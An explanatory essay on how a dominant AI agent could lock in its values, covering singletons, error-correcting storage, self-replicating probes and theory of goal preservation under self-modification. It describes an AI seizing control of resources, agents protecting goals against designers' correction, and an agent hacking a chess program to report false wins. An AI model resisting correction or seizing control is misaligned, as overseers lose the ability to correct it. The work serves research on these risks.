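# Value lock-in when one intelligent agent controls the resources

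## What a dominant agent is, and what it means to lock in values

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of the powerful are very likely to stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Writers on the long-term future connect it mainly with artificial intelligence, because a machine need not die and can make exact copies of itself. In the simplest case, a single artificial agent gains control of Earth's mines, factories, power stations, computers and weapons, and nobody remains who could take them back. The agent then sends machines to other stars. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi put the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². The question is whether the agent's original values would still determine what happens to all these resources a million years later,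 a period about 200 times the length of recorded history.

### Singletons and dominant agents

The usual term for a world under one authority is *singleton*. Bostrom's short philosophical note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, printed in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. At a minimum, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

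The definition is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could be one, if enough agents followed it and favoured others who did, so that holdouts found it in their interest to join. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

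Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A single authority could stop arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, because there would be no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Such pressures have often changed the values of states, so without them a singleton's values would be more likely to stay fixed. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is weak evidence for the forecast, because it has had few steps and none has yet produced a global authority.

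A *dominant agent* is narrower than a singleton. It is one agent, possibly running as many copies, with uncontested military and economic power. A world republic is a singleton but not a dominant agent, since its citizens hold many different values and elections shift policy among them. The closest concept in the literature is the "dominant institution" that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Such an institution has uncontested dominance at least for a time, and its goals give it a reason to keep that dominance. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) but not superintelligence. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

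*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way an agent might become dominant, in which the first developer of superintelligence uses its lead to shut down every other AI programme by force. Alignment, the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or overseers intended, could fail before the agent took control. The same question of lock-in would then arise about values nobody chose.

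### Why the definitions disagree

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability after. Values are locked in when powerful actors could at first have ended up with any of many values, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. For example, if twenty value systems each have a 5% chance of prevailing before an agent takes power, and two of them share 99% of the probability afterwards, values have been locked in, even though it is still open which of the two will prevail.

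The probabilities in this definition are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as chance. This distinguishes being 50% confident that an institution is very stable from being sure that it has a 50% chance of collapse. A value lock-in does not have to last forever, so one that ends after a billion years, when the civilisation meets aliens, still counts.

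In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies the catastrophes that could ruin humanity's future by which aspects of that future they lock in. Finnveden and colleagues quote his definition of lock-in, which requires key aspects of the civilisation's future to be "almost impossible to change". The two definitions often agree, but they differ on whether values are locked in when a ruler could change course and never will.

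Suppose a ruler has moved her mind onto a computer and no longer ages, and every soldier and police officer is a machine that obeys her. She could abolish the state religion with one order, but she is devout and avoids any argument that might shake her faith. On Ord's test, whether the religion is locked in depends on whose options count, since she can change it but her subjects cannot. The test is even harder to apply if we replace her with a machine built to want the religion kept, because it is unclear whether such a machine has the "option" of abolishing it in any useful sense. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the test for this reason. Under their own definition, the religion is locked in whether the ruler or the machine is in charge, because a well-informed observer would think it very likely to last.

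As they acknowledge, their definition has the drawback of not distinguishing a ruler who fixed her first guess in place from a society that reflected for thousands of years, settled on its values and would still listen to a good objection. This difference hardly matters for whether values can last, but it matters a great deal for whether they should.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill treats powerful people who could change things but won't as a central case. He finds "lock-in" an awkward word for this because it suggests that change is impossible, so he prefers "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. His example is a contest between the United States and China for world leadership after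 superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition, but which country won could still matter for the very long run. Persistent path-dependence and lock-in differ only in degree. Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, grants in *Here Are The Pathways* that MacAskill's phrase might be more precise, but keeps the shorter term.

The same group had proposed a definition that is easier to measure. *What is Lock-In?* defines a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within some margin of error, over a long interval. Even the Great Wall of China meets this definition. It could mislead when applied to a dominant agent, because an agent that valued growth above everything might rebuild its whole economy every century while only its values stayed constant.

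### Values, rulers, rules and procedures

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses "lock-in" for a society in which things like who holds power and which ideologies dominate are fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. Either can last without the other, since a dictator may hold power for ten thousand years while his values change, and a value may outlive everyone who first held it. A railway gauge can likewise outlast the equipment first built to it. EH.Net's article *Path Dependence* points out that none of the original early nineteenth-century equipment built to Stephenson's standard gauge is still in use. The gauge persists because each new piece of equipment has to fit what is already there.

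A rule can keep its wording while its meaning changes, as when courts reinterpret a constitution. MacAskill suggests that some values of the American founders have lasted over 250 years in "modified but recognisable form". Whether these count as the same values depends on how much variation one allows, and that would be much harder to judge over a million years.

An agent can also lock in a procedure for revising its values. Finnveden and colleagues think a machine could preserve goals such as reverence for a particular religion or a standing requirement that future decisions be democratic. The democratic requirement fixes how decisions are made but not their outcome. They think it could plausibly be good for an institution to change only through a few endorsed processes, such as voting or moral reflection, and they note that building such an institution might require some of the same methods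 as locking in a religion.

*Value drift* is change in an agent's or a society's values that its earlier self did not intend or endorse. An agent's values have drifted if its priorities shift as it learns, without any decision to change them, but not if it adopts a new policy because its own chosen method of reflection led there. The case is harder to classify when the approved method arrives, after many steps, at a conclusion the original agent would have found appalling. The answer depends on whether the agent endorsed the method itself or only the results it expected from the method. An agent that would veto the conclusion has locked in more than a procedure, regardless of what its charter says.

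Some modelling work suggests that the choice between fixed and revisable values matters even when no agent is close to dominant. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero modelled how norms evolve in human populations that use AI frequently, and found that the risk of value lock-in was prominent where alignment does not adapt as norms change. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill makes a related argument for aiming at an intermediate state that can steer itself toward a very good future, instead of at a finished utopia. His provisional list of what such a state needs includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it, so keeping the future open for long periods seems to require some lock-in.

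### Feasible, likely and desirable

Arguments about lock-in go wrong when people take evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue about feasibility. They hold that, given AGI, it will be technologically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. This claim doesn't address what a civilisation would have to give up. A civilisation that kept its values fixed by abandoning science and growth would satisfy it, though few people might want to live there.

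Showing that lock-in is likely, and not just possible, takes further argument. Karnofsky concedes that a government able to achieve lock-in might not choose it, but argues that an open society could close at many points, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in could close it indefinitely. If a society has a one in a thousand chance each year of entering a state that nothing leaves, the chance that it has entered one after 5,000 years is more than 99%. This argument depends on the yearly chance not shrinking toward zero, and Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society which had permanently pushed it that low would already have stabilised something. We still can't infer from the calculation which state the society would enter, or whether a single agent would be in charge.

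MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, though they do not calculate the odds. One reason is that a ruler could use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues, however, acknowledge that almost no humans may want an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change themselves.

Karnofsky calls lock-in a scary possibility by default, though he can imagine good versions, such as permanent protection for human rights. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that we should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but that removing the risk would be better (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

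In a hypothetical case from MacAskill and Assadi, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable forever. If a free future is worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95, so the safer option is worse. If the loss were half a percent instead of 5%, accepting the government would be better.

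### Five pictures of the long-run future

Whether any of this matters depends on what kind of future is in store. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish five possibilities:

- **Extinction.** Humanity almost certainly dies out within the next million years.
- **Evolution toward fitness.** Life spreads through the stars, and Darwinian pressure rapidly shapes it for maximal reproduction.
- **Moral convergence.** Reflection reliably leads intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
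- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point can anyone foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years.
- **Contingent stability.** Society can settle into any of many different shapes and hold it for millions or trillions of years, so early events decide which.

They defend contingent stability and think permanent unpredictability is unlikely. They also accept that someone could reasonably argue that the probable end point is extinction, evolution toward fitness or moral convergence. These positions are consistent, because many stable outcomes may be possible even if there is a strong tendency toward one of them.

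Of the five, moral convergence is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a dominant agent could keep whatever values it liked. If careful thought about ethics leads everyone to the same values, an agent could keep different ones only by avoiding such thought. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their claim would then fail for any institution with philosophical ambitions. MacAskill and Assadi give convergence less weight. They point out that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to learn it in order to keep his present preferences. That seems right about some dictators, but it shows only that convergence is not inevitable, not that it is rare.

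Evolution toward fitness normally needs rivals, as in the competitive futures Bostrom had explored in earlier work, and a dominant agent has none outside itself. The pressure would have to come from within, from copies or departments that gained resources faster than the rest. Karnofsky describes a similar future, in which military competition between advanced societies fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings. He distinguishes it from deliberate lock-in and from a third future of "true dynamism", in which important events stay unpredictable. He adds that people might have to protect such dynamism with specific measures, in which case the future would look unpredictable to its inhabitants but still depend on something stable.

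### What lasting control requires

For contingent stability to come about through a dominant agent, several things have to work at once and go on working:

1. The agent must store its values and copy them without error.
2. It must keep the same goals while it learns about the world and improves or replaces its own parts.
3. It must allocate resources across a vast economy, by central plan or by an internal market (prices and trade among its own parts), without handing power to parts that want something else.
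4. It must hold distant parts together, although a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive.
5. It must stop rebellion, decay and natural disaster from breaking its hold.

If a dominant agent failed to keep its rivals down, its values would have to survive competition with theirs. Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments that an agent could preserve information and prevent disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to their original goals, because they know of no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 59% chance that all five held. But successful storage makes drift easier to catch, because an agent with a perfect record of its original values can check its later versions against that record.

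## Storing and copying values without error

How hard it is to keep an accurate record of an agent's values depends on what the record contains, how often the agent repairs it and whether anything can damage all the copies at once.

### What would be stored

The simplest way to record values is as a written rule, such as a requirement that future decisions be democratic. A rule takes up almost no space, but it settles only the cases its writers thought of. The requirement for democracy, for example, doesn't settle whether a million copies of one digital mind should get a million votes. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about the Bible, whose writers recorded too little of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies.

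A utility function is more exact. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If an agent kept this function in a separate file that nothing it learned could alter, protecting the file would be most of what it takes to protect the agent's values. But someone has to write the function first, and although it is easy to write one that counts paperclips, nobody knows how to write one that covers everything a religious community cares about.

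The agent could also store a whole mind and consult it on new cases. This might be a whole-brain emulation (a working simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that has spent a long time learning the values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such a system could discuss many borderline cases with an institution's founders and keep enough data about the founders to predict what they would have thought about other cases. When a hard case came up, the agent would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, describe the case and ask for a judgement.

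A mind carries more information than a text because it contains the dispositions that produced its past judgements and would produce new ones. The text of the Bible takes up about 4 megabytes. An AI model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 terabytes, or 500,000 times as much.

A stored mind could confidently give answers that the founders would have rejected, so a larger record is not necessarily more faithful. Emulations pose another problem because people's goals are partly about themselves. If someone mainly wants to be happy, each copy will want its own happiness, so two perfect copies can come into conflict. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to give more control over goals than emulation would.

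### Voting and repair

A rule, a utility function and a digital mind are all strings of bits, so the same methods protect all of them. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, which is far worse than real hardware. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) worked out how such a memory decays if nobody repairs it. If the chance of a fault at each step is ε, a bit that starts correct is correct after *s* steps with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. At 1% a year, that probability falls to 57% after a century and to about 50%, the same as a coin toss, after 500 years.

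With three copies, the agent can take a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. After each vote, the agent overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority, so every year starts with identical copies. Without this repair, each of 35 copies would be about as likely to be wrong as right after 500 years, and so would a majority vote among them. Gács (1986) notes that even information a computer holds temporarily during a calculation decays and needs active maintenance.

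Five copies are still far too few for the timescales at issue here. Take a record of 10¹⁵ bits, enough for about sixty of the trillion-parameter models above, and repair it once a year for a billion years:

| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per year | Expected wrong votes in the whole record over 10⁹ years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10²² |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10¹⁹ |
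| 33 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.1 |
| 35 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.004 |
| 39 | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.000006 |

Thirty-five copies keep the expected number of errors below 0.01. Each further pair of copies makes a wrong vote about 25 times less likely, because one more copy has to fail in the same year. A much longer period therefore needs only a few more copies, and 39 would meet the same standard for a trillion years.

### Better codes and unreliable computers

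An error-correcting code gives this protection with less storage than whole copies. It adds check bits that each depend on several data bits. In a simple code, three check bits protect four data bits, and each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Three full copies of the four data bits would take twelve bits.

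Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, proved in 1948, gives the limit to this saving. If faults are random and occur at a fixed rate, a suitable code can make the chance of error as small as we like while using only a fixed multiple of the original space, provided the message is long enough. At a 1% fault rate, the limit is about 0.92 bits of data per stored bit, so the extra space could in principle be as little as 9% of the data, compared with 3,400% for 35 copies. The theorem does not directly provide the codes, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that the best ones now come close to the limit.

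The circuits that count votes or decode messages can fail too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the question of who will watch the watchman, since the parts that take the majority vote are themselves unreliable and their votes must be put to a vote in turn. Von Neumann calculated that if each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, and the voting device itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). If the device fails 8% of the time, repeated voting settles at an error rate of roughly 10%. If it fails at least one time in six, repeated voting eventually makes the output no better than a coin toss.

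Below that threshold, voting can keep the error rate steady, but the output is never more reliable than the last device in the chain. Von Neumann's first design also tripled the number of parts with each extra step, so a 160-step calculation would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

His second design avoided both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and "no" if at most 7% do. After every operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes many small votes among them, which moves the bundle back toward having all or none of its wires carry a signal. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion. In Shannon's example, 60,000-fold redundancy reduces a part's failure rate from one in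 200 operations to one in 10²⁰, so a machine as complex and fast as a brain could run for a century with about one error.

Under von Neumann's approach, a reliable computation of *w* steps needs about *w* log *w* operations. To keep the total chance of failure below some small δ, each step may fail with a probability of at most δ/*w*. Failures become exponentially rarer as redundancy rises, so the redundancy per step only has to grow with the logarithm of *w*/δ. Going from 10¹⁵ steps to 10³⁰ would therefore at most double the redundancy per step. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions, though some do need the logarithmic factor.

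### What redundancy costs

Finnveden and colleagues cite a rough calculation, from an online discussion of their report, that assumes more realistic hardware. It uses a fault rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, with daily votes among the copies to correct errors. Over a billion years, a single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. A petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) stored in three copies would still pick up about a million errors, but with five copies it would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

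The calculation then allows for accidents that destroy an entire site. It assumes that each of five sites holds a full set of data and has a 0.1% chance of loss per day, and that the owner replaces a lost site within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at all times for a billion years is then 99.96%. Five copies at each of five sites make 25, so 24/25 of the storage is redundant. The earlier example had a nearly 700 million times higher chance of a fault between repairs but needed only seven times as many copies per site.

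A commenter objected that a civilisation which gave up 96% of its storage might lose out to one that did not. That would be a serious handicap if it applied to all the data an economy produced, but only a few files need so much protection, such as the minds that make the final decisions. A petabyte stored 25 times over fits on a thousand 25-terabyte hard drives. Random errors are also a competitive handicap, as cancer is for an animal. They might split a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, so even a competitor that did not care about value drift would want to prevent such errors.

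Even without competitors, a dominant agent might be tempted to accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Its choice would depend on what it values. If modest resources can satisfy it, it loses little by giving up storage for safety. If it always wants more, most of what it wants lies in distant space and far in the future, where drift would do the most harm to its goals. An agent that cared less about later times, or did not mind the most likely kinds of drift, could reasonably use less protection. The lost storage therefore seems a weak obstacle to keeping a core record, though an agent might well protect its everyday systems less and tolerate occasional local errors.

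### Faults that strike every copy

All these figures assume that the data is discrete and that faults are independent. The first assumption looks safe, because nearly all AI systems already run on discrete numbers and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one as precisely as needed. Discreteness matters because when a machine copies a continuous quantity, such as the depth of a groove on a record, small deviations carry over into the next copy and add up. A digital machine removes them by rounding each reading to the nearest permitted value.

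Independence is a much stronger assumption. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to give every part the same fixed chance of failure, because that chance may vary with the part's inputs, history and surroundings. He also warned that without shuffled wires, a machine could keep repeating its mistakes.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year that something corrupts every copy in the same way. The chance of this happening at least once in a billion years is 63%, whether there are 35 copies or 35 million. In the worked example, random faults would cause an expected 0.004 errors over the same period, so almost all the remaining risk over such long periods comes from faults that the copies share.

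If every site runs the same repair program, a design flaw that makes the program misread a date or a rare pattern of bits will cause the same mistake at every site. The agent can reduce this risk by using different hardware and separately written programs at different sites, although programs written by one agent may still share the same flaws.

Simultaneous destruction is easier to guard against. Finnveden and colleagues observe that large accidents are rare and usually noticeable, because someone sees the earthquake or the system stops working. The agent can then rebuild the lost site from the others, so only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the whole record.

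Tampering is harder to deal with because a majority vote can work in the attacker's favour. If someone secretly changes more than half the copies, the next routine repair will overwrite the rest with the false version. In a post on digital error correction, Formation Research accept that it would make lock-in by AI systems more stable, so they propose targeting it to prevent or end a lock-in. They suggest adding random noise to an AI system's parameters while it runs, or building in regular restarts that wipe what it has learned.

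The noise would have to get past the error correction, and Formation Research concedes that it would probably also make the system less capable at everything else. Restarts could even help the agent, since Finnveden and colleagues recommend frequent resets to a tested state to prevent drift. A restart would weaken a lock-in only if someone else could take control during it, or if the system had to relearn its values from scratch.

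### Copying errors in self-replicating probes

An agent that expands into space also has to copy the machines that hold its values. Most of the thinking about copying errors over interstellar distances comes from the debate about why we see no alien spacecraft. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or moon, build several copies of itself and send them on. Even at 1% of the speed of light, such probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years.

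Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that self-replicating probes deteriorate over generations. Machine tools have limited accuracy, so a probe builds slightly imperfect tools, which build worse ones, until replication fails in what he calls an error catastrophe. In his toy model, each generation loses 5% of its function, and building stops once only 10% is left. A probe needs 500 years to build the first copy, and stars are 5 light years apart. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get past 225 light years, a distance that error-free probes would reach in about 45,000 years.

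Digital error correction does not directly answer this argument, because Kowald's probes fail even when their software is unchanged. But his formula assumes that each generation inherits all of its parent's defects and adds its own. A probe with an intact blueprint could use a standard that does not wear out, such as a wavelength of light, to check each new part against the blueprint and reject the bad ones. A daughter probe's defects would then depend on how accurately its parent could measure, and much less on how many generations came before.

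Kowald grants that such a probe is possible in principle. He points out that living cells face the same problem, since the ribosomes that build proteins are made partly of proteins. Above a critical level of accuracy, the errors settle at a steady rate, and cells normally operate above that level. Von Neumann had found a similar threshold for machines. According to Shannon, von Neumann argued that machines below a critical size can only build machines smaller than themselves, while some at or above that size can reproduce or even evolve.

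Kowald instead argues from incentives. Designers who live at most a few thousand years want quick results from nearby stars, so they choose fast, error-prone replication over slower replication that could continue forever. That may be true of mortal engineers, but an agent that does not die and wants its values to prevail in distant galaxies would have every reason to accept slower replication for the extra accuracy.

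Another worry is that copies could mutate. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites Sagan and Newman's 1983 argument that aliens would avoid self-replicating probes because the probes could mutate and become dangerous. It also gives the reply that engineers would design such machines with care, whereas evolution has no foresight.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, studied what happens if a mutation does get through. They imagined a mutated probe that no longer recognises the originals as its own kind and consumes them for raw material. In the standard equations for predators and prey, the two populations rise and fall in cycles because predators starve when prey runs short. But mutated probes could also mine asteroids. When the equations include this second source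 of material, the originals die out, and the mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have without any mutation.

For a dominant agent this would be worse than Kowald's outcome, since its machines would fill the galaxy while serving some other goal. Chen and colleagues advise designers against a "kill" code that disables badly mutated probes. They fear that linking a probe's self-recognition to its foraging could produce mutants that feed only on the originals and hold back the expansion. This advice suits a designer who only wants probes to spread, but an agent that cared what purpose its probes served would want mutants to stop working, even if that slowed the expansion.

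Their model assumes that some errors escape correction, so the question is how many. One archive of 10¹⁵ bits in each of the roughly 10²² accessible star systems, repaired yearly for a billion years, makes 10⁴⁶ bit-years. At the same 1% fault rate, 67 copies of each bit would keep the expected number of errors across all these archives below 0.01. Independent copying errors are therefore a poor reason to expect mutant probes, and a flaw in the copying program that every probe inherits would be a better one.

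Hardware may be the real bottleneck. Repair needs power and spare parts, so a probe far from home must make every component it uses. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a practising metallurgist asks whether anyone has worked out every step from asteroid material to finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, and whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more in transit. He suspects that these limits, rather than the basic laws of motion or computation, hold such probes back. Both questions are still open, and they matter less for an agent that stays near home, where a complete industry already exists.

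### Correct data and changed behaviour

Error correction would also remove much of the variation that evolution needs inside the agent's domain. Diseases, for example, evolve through mistakes in copying DNA or RNA. Finnveden and colleagues note that some variation would remain, since identical systems would work in different places and receive different information.

Error correction doesn't prevent this kind of change, because it only ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. A system that learns is supposed to change as it runs. Suppose an agent begins with the goal of protecting wilderness and manages forests for ten thousand years. Its working idea of wilderness may gradually shift toward the tidy, productive forests it knows best, even if every bit is stored and processed correctly. All 35 copies of the original file would still be perfect, but the agent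 would no longer be acting on what the file says.

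## Keeping the same goals while learning and improving

An agent can decide to change its goals, or its goals can shift as it learns. The forest manager's idea of wilderness shifted without any decision to change it. The best-known argument for stable goals covers only deliberate changes.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect their goals from modification. Suppose an agent wants to protect wilderness and considers an upgrade that would make it care about timber instead. It predicts that its upgraded self would cut down the forests. Because it judges that outcome by its present goal, it refuses the upgrade. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that an agent is more likely to pursue its present goals in the future if it still has them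 then.

The argument works for almost any goal, provided that the agent cares about outcomes, foresees that a different goal would lead it to act differently, and judges that future by its current goal. For example, an agent whose only rule is never to fell a tree itself has no reason to object to its successor felling thousands.

To keep its goals, an agent must also have nothing to gain from changing them. Omohundro discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their goals, and Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a criminal system that agrees to add respect for the law to its goals to stay out of prison. No one could pressure a dominant agent into such a bargain. But it may have made one while it was still weak, and it would then protect the amended goals as firmly as it would have protected the originals.

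Designers could also build an agent that does not resist changes to its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own survival has a version under which the agent accepts updates but otherwise acts as it would have under the original. The proof assumes that the world responds the same way to both versions, except that the goal's chance of survival may differ. A dominant agent with such a goal would keep it only as long as whoever could send updates wanted it to.

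### What the theorems cover

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three agent designs. In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The agent can also replace its utility function at any step.

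Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent rates the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
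- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self would actually do.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so a constant utility of 1 per step adds up to 10. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it no longer cares about winning.

| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it rewrites its goal | Choice |
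|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident, because it sees no difference between the options. The hedonistic agent will want to rewrite its goal, and in the worst case it will then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would keep its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

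The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess player would keep its utility function but might still hack the chessboard program to report a win. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in the model, because the agent's policy already covers how it will respond to everything it might see. An optimal policy responds correctly by definition, so the theorem cannot show whether a real, imperfect learner's goals would drift.

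Goal protection can also work against the designers. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specified its goal badly. If the designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges any later values to be worse by its present ones. A dominant agent of this kind might therefore lock in a rough, early version of its values.

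Real systems differ from these ideal agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when an AI system revises the process that chooses its successors, any guarantee about the old process needs checking again. It leaves open how well goals would survive a long series of such revisions.

### Trusting a successor that reasons as well as you do

An agent that wants to improve itself has to judge a successor whose decisions it cannot predict in detail, since a successor it could fully predict would hardly be smarter. It could instead check that the successor follows a general rule, such as acting only when it has proved that the action is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with this approach and named the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

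Suppose the agent and its successor both use the same system of axioms and rules, T. The agent knows that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs a further principle: if T proves a statement, the statement is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ", so that the principle is □φ → φ. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this only for statements φ that it can prove anyway:

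1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → φ", or "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ. It can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore φ. T can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and by checking that proof it also proves □L.
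5. From □L and step 3, T proves φ.

If the formal system an agent reasons in proved that its own safety proofs were always right, it would also prove every safety claim, including that destroying the archive of original values is safe. So an agent that insists on proof cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Nik Weaver noted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that such an agent cannot even verify its own reasoning before the upgrade.

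A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one, so the agent could give each successor slightly weaker axioms. But an agent that starts with 100 extra levels of trust runs out after 100 upgrades, and its successors get worse at mathematics with each one. Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help, because any descending chain of such systems ends after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but none gives a real agent a sensible set of beliefs. In one, the agent's axioms refer to an unknown number *k*, and a proof counts as trustworthy as long as *k* is above zero. Each handover lowers *k* by one. The agent cannot tell how large *k* is, although an outside mathematician can show that it may be as large as we like.

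Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, like a research assistant who only proves theorems. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. Those parts would stay the same, but the agent could not improve them either.

Another approach is to check successors one at a time. *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post by James Payor, describes a robot that counts as good if it takes some chocolate and approves only good successors. The definition fails if the robot needs a single short proof that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy. Payor's version instead proves in advance that the robot will be able to check each new successor when it arrives.

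Some researchers weaken what the agent claims to know. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents do not always know whether they know something, which blocks a step in Löb's argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that relies on reasoned estimates instead of proofs could plausibly trust itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. But nobody has yet worked out in detail how such a system would function.

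In *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. One such result assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes a related assumption, that the agent knows which choice will look best to its future self. If the agent can be wrong about this by up to ε, self-modification can look better than it should by up to ε. The agent would need ε to shrink as it learned, since even small errors could add up over a million upgrades.

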